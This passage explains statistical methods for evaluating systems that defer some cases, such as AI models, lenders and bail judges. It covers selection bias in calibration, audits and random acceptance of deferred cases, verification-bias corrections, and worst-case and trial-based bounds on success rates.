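*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician who co-wrote a similar paper in 2007, stresses that the error is in the estimate of what the choice is worth. The choice itself may be sensible. A related effect, the winner's curse, appears in bidding for contracts, where the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost.

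A confidence threshold has the same effect. Suppose a system faces 400 cases. Its true chance of success is 60% in 200 of them and 80% in the other 200. In each group, its estimate is 10 points too high for half the cases and 10 points too low for the other half.

| Estimate | Cases | True chance of success | Successes if it commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 80% in all | 80 |
| 70% | 200 | 60% in half, 80% in half | 140 |
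| 50% | 100 | 60% in all | 60 |

The errors cancel out within each group, so the estimates have no overall bias. But if the system commits only when its estimate is at least 80%, it takes the 100 cases marked 90%, all of which it overestimated, and succeeds on 80 of them.

The system can avoid this with Bayesian estimation, starting from how common each true chance is and then working out what each estimate implies. Here an estimate of 90% implies a true chance of 80%, and an estimate of 50% implies 60%, so the system should move each estimate halfway towards the average of 70%. It would then state 80% on the 100 cases it takes, and succeed on 80 of them.

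The correction works because a proper Bayesian estimate is the expected success rate given everything the system knows when it chooses. Choosing based on that knowledge therefore cannot make the estimate wrong on average. When a system picks the best of several actions, each estimate must also use the information in the others. If some estimates are much noisier than others, the correction can also change which action looks best. For example, a 90% estimate from a handful of trials may drop below an 85% estimate from hundreds.

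This correction depends on realistic starting assumptions. If the true chance of success were 70% in all 400 cases and the errors were 20 points, an estimate of 90% would mean a true chance of only 70%. Lowering the estimate halfway, to 80%, would still leave it 10 points too high. To learn how large the errors are, the developer needs outcomes from a range of cases, including the kinds that the system usually defers.

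### When the decision to commit moves separately from the stated probability

A language model often decides for itself whether to answer, and its decision may not follow its stated probability. Aggarwal (2026) tested this in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* by asking 12 models whether the price of a financial asset would be higher ten trading days later. The 40 cases all postdated the models' training data, and the price rose in half of them. A model could answer with a probability, search the web or decline. Unlike some scoring rules, the prompt stated no confidence threshold for answering. Aggarwal treated declining as correct because price movements over such short periods are close to coin flips.

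The models answered 6.5% of the time when given only the question, 14.8% when given two past prices, and 54.0% when given a full panel of technical indicators. When the panel belonged to a different asset, the rate was only 3.5%. Yet the stated probabilities stayed close to 50%, differing from it by an average of 4.7 points with only the question and 7.7 points with the full panel.

A separate experiment on 24 events suggests that how often models answered depended more on the panel's appearance than on its contents. Models answered 24.5% of the time with a short panel and 37.6% with a full one. When Aggarwal replaced every figure in the full panel with values from another date, they still answered 36.8% of the time.

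An explicit rule might have prevented most of these answers. If an answer had counted only when the probability was at least 15 points from 50%, the commitment rate with the full panel would have been 7.5%. Asking the models to judge before they acted whether the question was predictable also cut the rate from 54.0% to 10.2%.

The answers the models did give were poor. Their Brier score, the average squared error of the stated probability, was 0.281, worse than the 0.250 from always answering 50%. Comparing averages would not have revealed this, because the mean stated probability was 49.1% and prices rose in 50.6% of the answered cases. But when the models stated a probability between 55% and 65%, prices rose only 35.3% of the time, and when they stated one between 35% and 45%, prices rose 66.7% of the time. The AUROC was 0.346, below the 0.5 expected from chance.

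The results call for caution because the paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher and has not been peer reviewed. Aggarwal ran similar tests on cryptocurrency, sport and weather, but only the original and cryptocurrency sets had sealed outcomes to check the answers against. The weather panel included a rain forecast that may have had predictive value, so answering there was not clearly a mistake. The effect also varied widely between models. In the experiment with the altered panels, three models from one developer accounted for most of it, while four models never answered and three nearly always did.

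The 257 answers behind the reversed ranking are weaker evidence than 257 independent answers would be, because they cover only 40 cases and the models agreed with one another 90% of the time on any given case. The models tended to predict that recent price trends would continue, so if trends happened to reverse on the dates of those cases, most of the answers would have been wrong together.

The claim that stated probabilities barely moved also has a selection problem, because the prompt asked for a probability only when a model chose to answer. The 4.7-point figure comes from roughly 31 answers and the 7.7-point figure from 257, with a different mix of models and cases. The probabilities the models would have given when they declined are unknown. The experiment clearly shows that the panel changed how often these models committed, but it provides weaker evidence that their underlying estimates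 stayed the same.

### A procedure for checking calibration

The check requires the evaluator to record a stated probability for every case, including deferred ones, before anyone decides whether to commit. The evaluator groups the committed cases by stated probability and plots each group's success rate against its average stated probability. The average is safer than the midpoint of the group's range because the threshold for committing can fall inside that range. If the threshold is 80%, for example, all the committed cases in a group covering 75% to 85% lie in the upper half.

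Each point needs a case count and an interval. A 95% interval runs from about 83% to 94% for 90 successes in 100 cases, and from about 70% to 97% for 18 successes in 20. The result can also change with the grouping, so more than one is worth trying. In Aggarwal's data, the expected calibration error, a common summary of the gap between stated and observed rates, was 0.079 with five groups and 0.211 with ten.

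The same plot should show, for each confidence level, the share of cases on which the system committed. Where that share is zero, the evaluator should shade the range and not draw the curve through it. To extend the curve into the shaded range, the evaluator needs outcomes from a sample of deferred cases.

These shares also help show what the deferral rule depends on. If it depends only on confidence, the share jumps from zero to 100% at the threshold. If the system committed on only half of its 70% forecasts, another factor determined which ones, and the evaluator needs to identify it unless it was a deliberate random draw. Comparing the committed and deferred cases at that level may show that most of the deferred ones involved new accounts, for example.

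The next step is to check whether that feature also affects success. Suppose the permission system in the first refund example had let 20 of the 100 flagged refunds through, and 10 of them succeeded. At a stated probability of 70%, the curve would show 100 successes in 120 cases, or 83%. Splitting those cases by account age would reveal the distortion, with a success rate of 50% for new accounts and 90% for the others. If the permission system defers every refund for a new account, the evaluator can't make this comparison and can claim calibration only for older accounts.

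Recorded features won't include everything a human reviewer noticed. If cases are assigned to reviewers roughly at random, the evaluator can compare strict reviewers with lenient ones at the same stated confidence. If the cases strict reviewers approve succeed more often, the reviewers are probably using information that the forecasts lack, and the calibration curve describes the combined judgement of the system and its reviewers.

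## Obtaining outcomes for deferred cases

An evaluator has to find out how the system would have done on the cases it deferred to calculate the overall success rate or extend the calibration curve below the threshold. Sometimes this takes little work, because the system has already produced an answer and someone only needs to save it. In other cases, the organisation has to let the system act on cases it would normally hand over, and accept the resulting mistakes.

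### Saving answers, or requiring them

If the system computes an answer before deciding whether to release it, the easiest method is to log that answer and its stated probability for every case before the deferral rule applies. An answer logged later, after a person has started on the case, may draw on that person's work. When staff establish the correct answer to a deferred case as part of their normal work, the evaluator can score the logged answer against it. The method is least useful for agents, which often hand over a task before they have an answer to log.

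If nobody saved an answer, the evaluator can run a test copy of the system and require one. In two papers that did this, the models failed most of the cases they would have deferred. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), a language model that answered questions from retrieved documents got 53.8% right when it chose to answer and 10.9% right when it had to answer questions it had declined. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) altered a model's output probabilities so that it could not begin a refusal. The forced answers succeeded on 14% of the tasks the model would have declined, compared with 42% of all tasks. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the figures were 1% and 15%.

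*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) took problems that a model trained with a penalty for errors had declined and gave them to a sibling model trained without the penalty. On one set of mathematics problems, the sibling solved a third of the declined ones. This result shows how hard those problems were for a closely related model, but the model that declined them might have done better or worse.

A system that is required to answer may also give a different answer from the one it would have given freely. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three language models 1,000 true-or-false logic questions, with and without "Unknown" as a third option. With the option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average. When the researchers removed the option and repeated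 the questions on which the models had chosen it, the models got about 66% right. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Triangular" had nearly the same effect, so the models were reacting partly to the mere presence of a third option. On questions with four possible answers, adding "Unknown" made little difference.

The 66% overstates what the models knew, because guessing gets half of true-or-false questions right. If they knew some of the answers and guessed the rest, they knew about a third of the answers to the questions they had declined. Without the extra option, they were right on about 79% of all the questions, so the ones they declined were harder than average. Their deferrals therefore carried some information about difficulty, even though the prompt caused many of them.

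The wording of the demand can matter too. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow* (2024) tried four increasingly forceful instructions to make models choose an option on a political questionnaire. Two versions of GPT-4 gave few or no valid answers under any of them. The Llama 2 models complied with plain instructions but stopped complying when the prompt threatened bad consequences. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared one-word answers with free replies from 105 models. The most common answers usually stayed the same, but the models' ranking by how unusual their answers were differed considerably between the two formats. *GYROval* (2026) notes that earlier studies disagree about which way forced choice shifts answers. These studies mostly asked about opinions and preferences, so they show that the format can change an answer but not how much accuracy suffers.

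An evaluator can check for this by also requiring answers on the committed cases. If the required answers to the 600 committed cases in the 1,000-case record match the answers the system gave when it could defer, the test copy is probably a fair substitute on those cases. A poor match would cast doubt on the deferred cases too, but a good match is less conclusive about them, because the system was less confident on the deferred cases and a change of prompt may affect its answers more there.

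### Running the system while someone else decides

In a parallel run, also known as *shadow mode*, the system receives real cases and records what it would do while a person or an older system makes the decisions. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests parallel runs for high-risk uses in clinical and research software, because nobody acts on the outputs at first and patients face no added risk. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places them after simulator tests and before a limited live trial, in which the new system decides a small share of real cases. The extra work is mostly computing and comparing the two sets of decisions.

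The weakness of a parallel run is that only the other party's decisions have consequences. If staff decide the 400 deferred cases, the evaluator can count how often the system agreed with them, but agreement isn't the same as success. If each case has a single right answer, the system's agreement rate and success rate differ by at most the staff's error rate. The staff in the earlier example succeeded on 392 of the 400 cases, so if someone has checked those results independently, the system's agreement rate is within two percentage points of its success rate.

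That reasoning fails when the person who takes over changes the outcome. Suppose a system warns that a machine will break down, and a technician replaces a part, so the machine keeps running. Even if the warning was correct, it looks like a false alarm because the breakdown never happened. The evaluator needs to score the warning against something the repair did not alter, such as the condition of the old part.

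With agents, the problem grows at each step. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes shadow mode as running an agent on real inputs while blocking external changes and irreversible actions. An agent that tries to email a supplier in this mode can't send the message, so it gets no reply, and the run can't show what it would have done next. Running an agent in parallel with a person therefore gives good evidence about the first action on which they differ, but much weaker evidence about everything after that.

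### Drawing a random sample

Someone still has to decide whether the saved answers were right. If this requires specialists, checking all 400 may be too expensive, but a random sample is enough to estimate the success rate. Suppose the evaluator draws 80 of the 400 deferred cases at random, and experts establish the correct decision in each without seeing the system's answer. If the system's logged answer is right in 44 of them, the estimated success rate on deferred cases, a₀, is 44 ÷ 80 = 55%. This is the value assumed earlier, so the overall success rate is again 79%.

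The standard error of a₀ is √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 80), or about 5.6 points. Because only 40% of cases are deferred, the standard error of the overall rate is 0.4 × 5.6, or about 2.2 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 79%, from roughly 74.5% to 83.5%. For these 1,000 cases, the interval is a little narrower, about 75% to 83%, because the evaluator has seen a fifth of the deferred cases. For future cases of the same kind, the interval is slightly wider, because coverage and the committed success rate could also vary by chance.

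The 80 audited cases raise the effective sample size, calculated as before, from about 6.5 to about 335.

Weighting gives the same estimate in a form that also works for more complicated samples. Each scored case gets a weight of one divided by its chance of being scored. Committed cases were certain to be scored, so they have a weight of 1, while deferred cases had a one-in-five chance, so those sampled have a weight of 5. The estimated number of successes is 570 × 1 + 44 × 5 = 790, or 79% of the 1,000 cases. This works because a deferred success enters the sample one time in five and then counts as five, so on average it counts once. Every case must have a nonzero chance of being scored (the positivity condition), and the evaluator must know that chance. The evaluator set it here, but estimating it afterwards from the data would require stronger assumptions.

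To choose the sample size, the evaluator first decides how large a margin of error is acceptable in the overall rate. With c as coverage, the number of deferred cases to sample is:

n = (1.96 × (1 − c) ÷ margin)² × a₀ × (1 − a₀)

Before sampling, a₀ is unknown, so the safe choice is 0.5, which gives the largest n. With 40% of cases deferred, the results are:

| Margin of error in the overall rate | Sample from a very large number of deferred cases | Sample from exactly 400 deferred cases |
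|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 62 | 54 |
| ±3 points | 171 | 120 |
| ±2 points | 385 | 197 |

If a system defers only 10% of its cases, the evaluator needs to sample about 11 of them to estimate the overall success rate to within three points, because deferred cases have so little effect on that rate. Estimating a₀, the success rate on deferred cases, to within ten points takes about 97 cases whatever the coverage. Each group the evaluator wants to report separately also needs about 97 cases for the same margin.

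Experts make mistakes, and these matter most when the system is rarely wrong. If experts misjudge 5% of yes-or-no decisions at random, a true success rate of 55% will appear as 54.5%, but a true rate of 97% will appear as about 92%.

Experts also can't supply an outcome that never occurred, such as repayment of a refused loan, so an evaluator may look for a substitute. *How Costly is Noise* (2021) used mortgage applicants' repayment of other debts, which appeared in their credit reports even if the lender had refused the mortgage. More than 90% of the applicants had at least one other loan product. The paper could test how well other debts predicted mortgage default only among approved applicants, so it had to assume a similar relationship among the rest.

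### Verification bias and how to correct it

In medicine, the definitive test for a disease is often invasive or expensive, so doctors use it mainly on patients whose first test was abnormal. If researchers judge the first test only by the patients who had the definitive one, their estimates have *verification bias*. This bias distorts *sensitivity*, the share of people with the disease whom the first test flags, and *specificity*, the share of people without the disease whom it clears.

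*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Most of those with an abnormal scan then have a biopsy, but only a tenth of those with a normal scan do.

| Scan | People | Biopsied | Cancer found | No cancer found | Estimated cancers among all | Estimated cancer-free among all |
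|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 25 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 35 | 50 | 350 |

Among people who had a biopsy, 55 had cancer, and the scan had flagged 50 of them, an apparent sensitivity of 91%. It had cleared 35 of the 60 who did not have cancer, an apparent specificity of 58%.

Begg and Greenes's 1983 correction applies the cancer rate among biopsied people to everyone with the same scan result. Two-thirds of the biopsied people with abnormal scans had cancer, which gives an estimate of 66.7 cancers among all 100 people with abnormal scans. One in eight biopsied people with normal scans had cancer, which gives an estimate of 50 among all 400. The corrected sensitivity is 66.7 ÷ 116.7, or 57%, and the corrected specificity is 350 ÷ 383.3, or 91%. The correction reverses the earlier impression that the scan had high sensitivity and low specificity.

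This correction also uses weights: 100 ÷ 75 for each biopsied person with an abnormal scan and 400 ÷ 40 = 10 for each with a normal one. Unlike in the audit of 80 cases, nobody chose the 40 people at random, so the correction assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. If doctors also picked people with worrying symptoms, cancer would be more common among the 40 than among the other 360, and the corrected sensitivity would be too low. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes an extended version that evaluators can use when several screening tests influenced the choice.

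Even when the assumption holds, the correction can depend on a few people. Each cancer found after a normal scan counts as ten in the estimate. Cronin and Vickers show that the corrected sensitivity would have been 77% if the 40 biopsies had found two cancers, 87% if they had found one, and 100% if they had found none. They also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which 10% had the definitive test. The corrected AUROC was right on average, but it varied as much as it would in a fully verified study of 100 people.

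Real studies differ in how much their corrected sensitivity depends on a few missed cases. One study that Cronin and Vickers examined reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a cervical cancer test, with no missed cases among the patients who had the definitive examination. A single missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%. Another study, on heart disease, found 32 missed cases, and changing that number to 25 or 40 moved the corrected sensitivity of 65% by only three points.

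An organisation creates the same bias in its own records if experts review only the deferred cases that led to complaints. If it selects at least some of the cases for review at random, it does not have to guess how the unreviewed cases differ.

### Letting some deferred cases go ahead

When an outcome exists only if someone acts, the organisation can let the system act on a small random share of the cases it would have deferred. This makes sense only where errors are cheap and someone can reverse them. At the earlier costs of $100 per error and $20 per deferral, acting on the 80 sampled cases would have led to 36 errors, costing $3,600, and saved $1,600 in deferrals. The net cost would have been $2,000, or $25 per case. For the large payments, with a 97% chance of success and a $10,000 cost per error, acting on 80 cases would cost an average of $24,000 in errors.

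The payment company Stripe used this method to evaluate its fraud detection. In a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat explains that Stripe could not observe whether a blocked payment was fraudulent, so it let a random few through. In his invented example, a model scores a million payments and blocks the 100,000 that score above 50, except for a random 5%. Of the 5,000 high-scoring payments that go through, 4,000 are fraudulent. Since one in 20 was let through, each is given a weight of 20, for an estimated 80,000 frauds among the high-scoring payments. Another 10,000 frauds are among the low-scoring payments, so the model catches an estimated 80,000 of 90,000, or 89%. Counting only the low-scoring payments would put the fraud rate at about 1%, while the estimate for all payments is 9%.

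Letting through a flat 5% of payments above the threshold means spending much of the money on near-certain frauds. Manapat therefore recommends letting through more payments just above the threshold, where fraud is least certain, and very few with the highest scores. For each payment, the evaluator has to log the probability of letting it through, its score, the original decision and the action taken.

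Suppose the system would succeed on 70% of the 200 deferred cases nearest the threshold and on 40% of the other 200. The evaluator samples 30% of the first group and 10% of the second, and finds 42 successes in 60 cases and 8 in 20. Weighting these successes by 3⅓ and 10 gives 140 + 80 = 220, the correct total. Without weights, the evaluator would see 50 successes in 80 cases and estimate a₀ at 62.5%, above the true 55%. This design causes 30 errors, compared with 36 when every deferred case had the same chance of being sampled, but the margin of error in the overall rate grows from 4.4 to 4.9 percentage points.

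Very unequal probabilities make the estimate unstable. A payment that had one chance in 10,000 of going through has a weight of 10,000, and Manapat reports that Stripe's estimates jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the 90-day period they covered. Repeated attempts are also a problem, because a fraudster may try the same card ten times and those attempts are not independent evidence. Manapat's solution is to allow or block the whole checkout session at random. When an agent retries a failed task, all of its attempts should likewise be allowed or blocked together.

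### What lenders learned from random acceptance

Monedo, which made small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have refused. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) report in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that 66% of these loans went bad, meaning the borrower was behind on payments for at least three months in a row. Among the 39,579 loans approved in the usual way, 39% went bad. When the researchers estimated a credit model's AUROC from the usual loans alone, their estimates typically differed from its AUROC on the random sample by about 0.12.

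The 66% bad rate must come from a different mix of applicants than the rest of Monedo's data. Even if all 18,047 refused applications in the file would have gone bad, the bad rate across accepted and refused applications would be only about 58%. The file probably leaves out many refusals, because 69% of its ordinary decisions are acceptances, while Kozodoi and colleagues put Monedo's historical acceptance rate at 20% to 40%. A random sample represents the cases it was drawn from, so combining it with records of a different mix can give the wrong overall rate.

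Random acceptance also depends on staff following instructions. In *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2007) worked with a South African lender whose computers randomly selected some rejected applicants for loan officers to approve. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Small Consumer Loans for the Working Poor in South Africa*, the sample was 787 people whom the officers considered close to creditworthy. The officers had a financial incentive to avoid risk, and they approved only 53% of the applicants they were told to approve. If they picked the safer applicants, the repayment records would again come from a selected sample, and weights based on the computer's instructions would not correct for that selection.

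In a later experiment with a bank near Manila, staff did not know about the randomisation. Karlan and Zinman describe the experiment in *Microcredit in Theory and Practice* (2011). A scoring program rejected applicants below 31 points, accepted those above 59, and randomised decisions for the rest, with a 60% chance of approval for scores of 31 to 45 and an 85% chance for scores of 46 to 59. The lender could use the results to revise its scoring model, but they gave no information about applicants below 31, who had no chance of a loan. Of the 1,272 applicants whom the program approved at random, 351 never received a loan, some because further checks reversed the decision and others because they did not go ahead.

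These experiments also show why deliberate commitment raises ethical questions. The South African loans were profitable for the lender, though less than its usual loans, and the people offered them were more likely to keep their jobs and less likely to go hungry. But they reported more stress and depression. In the Manila study, borrowers ended up with fewer businesses and employees and a slightly lower sense of well-being, although they coped better with risk. Neither lender told applicants that chance played a part. An organisation that tests an AI system this way exposes its customers to similar effects, and it will miss those effects if it counts only its own losses.

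### How much to spend on learning

Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, asks how a decision-maker should weigh the potential losses from accepting doubtful cases against the value of learning their outcomes. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, set out the simplest version, in which all cases look alike and have the same unknown chance of success. The scoring has the same form as the earlier rule with a threshold τ. If τ is 0.8 and the chance of success is known, the best policy is to accept whenever that chance exceeds 80%.

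When the success rate for a type of case is unknown, accepting a case also produces a label that improves later decisions. Suppose a new type of refund succeeds either 95% or 45% of the time, with equal odds, so the current estimate is 70%. If an error costs $100 and a deferral costs $20, acting on one of these refunds costs $10 more on average than deferring it, so ten trials cost an extra $100 on average. If the trials showed which rate was correct, and 1,000 more such refunds were due, the organisation would defer them all at the 45% rate and act on them all at the 95% rate, saving $15 on each. The average gain over deferring them all would be $7,500.

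Wei proves that the best policy starts by accepting some cases with an estimated chance of success below 80%, because the information is worth the expected loss. As labels accumulate and there is less left to learn, the policy raises its threshold towards 80%. When cases fall into a limited number of types, the best policy applies this rule separately to each type.

If later gains count for somewhat less than earlier ones, as this result assumes, the decision-maker stops accepting once the estimate falls below the threshold and never starts again, because rejected cases produce no labels. An unlucky run of early failures can therefore lead it to permanently reject a type of case that would have been worth accepting. Wei shows that to maximize average reward over an unlimited future instead, the policy should always keep some chance of acceptance, however poor the results so far.

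No longer accepting the system's answers on some types of case may minimise an organisation's costs, but it can leave an evaluator with no new evidence about those types, even if the system later improves. Choe and colleagues argue that safety-critical uses may need a policy that gives every kind of input some chance of an answer. Where a wrong action could do serious or permanent harm, the organisation can apply that policy by logging the answers for experts to check, without anyone acting on them.

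## Setting limits when deferred outcomes stay unknown

Sometimes nobody can audit the deferred cases, because the outcomes never occurred or letting the system act would be too dangerous. The record still limits what the overall success rate could be. If the system in the 1,000-case record would have failed on all 400 deferred cases, its overall success rate would be 57% (570 out of 1,000). If it would have succeeded on all of them, the rate would be 97% (970 out of 1,000). These *worst-case bounds* require no assumption about why the system deferred.

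### How coverage sets the range

With c for coverage and a₁ for the committed success rate, as before, the bounds are:

c·a₁ ≤ overall success rate ≤ c·a₁ + (1 − c)

The range is as wide as the share of cases the system deferred, 1 − c, so a system that defers 40% of its cases has a range of 40 points. The upper bound is one minus the silent failure rate, which is 3% here. If the 1,000 cases are a random sample from a longer stream, sampling error extends the range by about 3 points below 57% and 1 point above 97%. A longer record would shrink those margins but not the 40 points that come from deferral.

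Although this range is wide, it shows that the system certainly meets a requirement of 50% overall and misses one of 98%. The record is not enough to determine whether the system meets a requirement of 80%.

Ranking two systems is harder. The rival from the earlier comparison deferred only 5% of its cases, so its range is much narrower.

| | Original system | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 60% | 95% |
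| Committed success rate | 95% | 88% |
| Lowest possible overall success rate | 57% | 83.6% |
| Highest possible overall success rate | 97% | 88.6% |

The rival's range lies inside the original system's range. The original system could be up to 13.4 points better or 31.6 points worse than the rival, a span of 45 points, which is the sum of the two systems' deferred shares.

One system is certain to be better than another only if its lowest possible overall success rate is above the other's highest. Suppose two systems each defer 20% of cases, and the first never fails on the cases it commits to. Its overall success rate could still be as low as 80%, so it is certain to beat the second only if the second fails on more than a quarter of its own committed cases.

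The easiest assumption to defend narrows the range only slightly. If the system defers when its confidence is low, it would probably do no better on deferred cases than on committed ones. Assuming this lowers the upper bound from 97% to 95% and leaves the lower bound at 57%. Learning actual outcomes narrows the range more. If the evaluator learns what would have happened in any 80 of the deferred cases, and the system would have succeeded in 44, the range shrinks to between 61.4% and 93.4%. These limits hold even if the 80 cases came from customer complaints. A random audit of the same size narrows the range much further, because it also provides evidence about the other 320 deferred cases.

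The same calculation works at a single confidence level. In the earlier refund example, the system gave 200 refunds a 70% chance of success, the permission system held back half, and 90 of the other 100 succeeded. The true success rate at that level could be anything from 45% to 95%, so we can't tell from the record whether the forecasts were too high or too low.

### Using a lenient judge's record to test a stricter rule

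Organisations often want to use past human decisions to evaluate an AI system that has never made a decision. Bail is the best-known example. As with loans, the files contain an outcome only if the judge released the defendant.

An evaluator can use the record to work out how a stricter rule would have performed, but not a looser one, because the outcomes of deferred cases are unknown. For example, raising the refund system's threshold from 80% to 90% only removes cases with known results, so the evaluator can recalculate the success rate from the cases that remain.

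*The Selective Labels Problem* uses this asymmetry in a method called *contraction*, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose two judges each decided 1,000 cases drawn at random from the same pool. The lenient judge released 900 defendants, of whom 180 reoffended or missed court. The strict judge released 700, of whom 120 did. To compare an algorithm with the strict judge, an evaluator would:

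1. Take the 900 defendants whom the lenient judge released, since all of them have outcomes.
2. Rank them by the risk that the algorithm predicts.
3. Remove the riskiest 200, which leaves 700 and so matches the strict judge's release rate of 70%.
4. Count the failures among those who remain and divide by all 1,000 cases.

If 90 of the 200 removed defendants had failed, 90 failures remain, a failure rate of 9%. The strict judge's rate was 12%, so the algorithm appears to do better at the same release rate. Both rates are shares of all cases, including detained defendants, so they correspond to the silent failure rate.

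The method requires no assumption about why judges detained some people. A judge may have noticed something in court that no file records, but the outcomes of the 900 released defendants are still known.

Contraction works only if the judges receive comparable defendants, which random assignment provides. Otherwise, the lenient judge may have had easier cases. The method can't test a release rate above the most lenient judge's 90%, and its estimate will be imprecise if that judge decided only a few cases.

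Contraction also leaves out the 100 defendants whom the lenient judge detained, because their outcomes are unknown. An algorithm choosing from all 1,000 defendants might have released 30 of those 100 in place of 30 whom contraction kept on the release list. If 10 of the 30 it replaced had failed, it would have had between 80 and 110 failures, still fewer than the strict judge's 120. But if it had released 60 of the detained defendants in place of 60 others, 15 of whom had failed, the range would be 75 to 135. That range includes 120, so the comparison would be undecided. Contraction is therefore most reliable when the algorithm would also have detained most of the people whom the lenient judge detained.

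*The Selective Labels Problem* tested contraction on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice, and found it useful for comparing human decisions with machine predictions. For bail, though, nobody can fully check such a comparison, because nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released.

### Why a randomised comparison can work without the missing outcomes

Contraction compares an algorithm with a judge. A court may instead want to know whether an algorithm's advice improves the judge's own decisions. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, showed that a randomised trial can determine this exactly, apart from sampling error, even though it can't determine how often the judge is wrong.

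A judge can err by releasing a defendant who goes on to commit an offence (a harmful release) or by detaining one who would not have offended (a needless detention). The files show every harmful release but not which detentions were needless. Suppose a court handles 2,000 cases and shows the judge the algorithm's advice in a random half of them.

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new offence | 560 | 540 |
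| Released, new offence (harmful release) | 140 | 110 |
| Detained | 300 | 350 |
| Needless detentions, if 750 in each group would not offend | 190 | 210 |
| Needless detentions, if 850 in each group would not offend | 290 | 310 |

The number of needless detentions depends on how many defendants would not have offended if released, which nobody knows. But random assignment makes that number about the same in both groups. Each defendant who would not have offended is either released or needlessly detained, so the group that released 20 fewer of them needlessly detained about 20 more, whether the unknown total is 750 or 850.

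Per 1,000 cases, the advice therefore leads to 30 fewer harmful releases and 20 more needless detentions, which is 10 fewer errors overall. But if a needless detention is twice as bad as a harmful release, the advice does more harm than good.

D’Amour points out that evaluators can get the same result from two rates they may already track, the release rate and the failure rate across all cases. With ℓ as the cost of a needless detention relative to a harmful release, the formula is:

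change in risk = (1 + ℓ) × change in failure rate − ℓ × change in release rate

Here the failure rate fell by 3 points and the release rate by 5. If the two errors count equally, the change in risk is 2 × (−3) − (−5) = −1 point, which is again 10 fewer errors per 1,000 cases. D'Amour argues that it helps to state the relative weight of the two errors openly, because different people may bear them. A lender that approves a bad loan sees the default and pays for it, but when it refuses someone who would have repaid, the applicant bears most of the harm and the lender never observes the mistake.

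The design allows the judge to use impressions that aren't recorded in any file, but it requires that the advice affect the outcome only through the judge's decision. If a judge told defendants about their risk scores and this changed their behaviour, the two groups would no longer be comparable. Advice in one case must also not influence the judge's decisions in other cases.

An organisation could use the same design to compare two deferral rules for one AI system. Suppose it sends refunds at random to a strict or a loose permission system, and the loose one lets through 70 more successes and 30 more failures per 1,000 cases. The AI system would have succeeded equally often in both groups, so the strict rule must have blocked 70 more refunds that would have succeeded. This reasoning does not work for comparing the original system with its rival, because they use different predictors and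 their total numbers of successes would differ.

### Why a system that never acted can only be bounded

A court or lender may also want to know how well an AI system would do with no human involved. As in the microlending example, an evaluator can get the system's recommendation for every old case, but knows the outcome only where a person's decision produced one.

Suppose loan officers refused 300 of 1,000 applications, and an AI system would have granted 100 of those. Both would refuse the other 200, so they are both right or both wrong about each one, and these cases don't affect how the system compares with the officers. Where the officers granted a loan, the repayment record shows who was right. Only the 100 applications that the system alone would have granted leave the comparison uncertain.

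For a comparison with a single group of human decisions, D’Amour gives the width of the range for the difference in risk as:

width = (1 + ℓ) × share of cases that people refused and the AI system would have granted

Here ℓ is the cost of refusing a good applicant relative to the cost of a default. When the two costs are equal, the width is 2 × 10% = 20 points. The factor of two appears because each ambiguous case can count in favor of either the officer or the AI system. The officer made the error if the applicant would have repaid, and the AI system made it if the applicant would have defaulted.

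Suppose the AI system would have refused 60 of the 700 loans that the officers granted, and that 35 of those 60 borrowers defaulted and 25 repaid. The officers made 35 errors on these loans and the AI system would have made 25, which is 10 fewer. On the 100 ambiguous loans, it could make anywhere from 100 fewer errors than the officers to 100 more. Its total error rate could therefore be anywhere from 11 percentage points lower than the officers' to 9 points higher.

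This range does not show which is better, but the AI system makes fewer errors overall if fewer than 55 of the 100 ambiguous applicants would have defaulted. Someone who knows the lending market may be able to judge whether that is plausible. If a default costs five times as much as refusing a good applicant, the break-even point falls to about 42.

A randomised trial that assigns cases to two groups of human decision-makers can narrow the range. Of the 740 loans the AI system would grant, the officers above granted 640, of which 600 were repaid and 40 defaulted. Suppose the lender had randomly assigned another 1,000 applications to more permissive officers. Suppose also that the AI system would again grant 740, and that these officers granted 680 of those, of which 590 were repaid and 90 defaulted.

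Random assignment makes the two sets of 740 comparable. The stricter officers' results show that at least 600 in each set would repay, and the permissive officers' results show that at least 90 would default. That leaves 50 ambiguous, compared with 100 using the stricter officers' results alone and 60 using the permissive officers' alone. At equal costs, the AI system's error rate could now be anywhere from 1 point lower to 9 points higher than the stricter officers', so the evidence looks much less favourable to the system than before.

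Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that ranges of this kind are the narrowest possible without further assumptions. D'Amour notes that these ranges improve on the approach in *The Selective Labels Problem*, which bounds the algorithm's performance using only the most lenient decision-maker. In this example, that approach would give a range of 12 points.

### A trial of bail recommendations in Wisconsin

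Ben-Michael and colleagues applied these methods to their own trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. The PSA uses a person's age and criminal history to score their risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent crime. A formula then recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. In each case, the judge had an even chance of seeing the recommendation.

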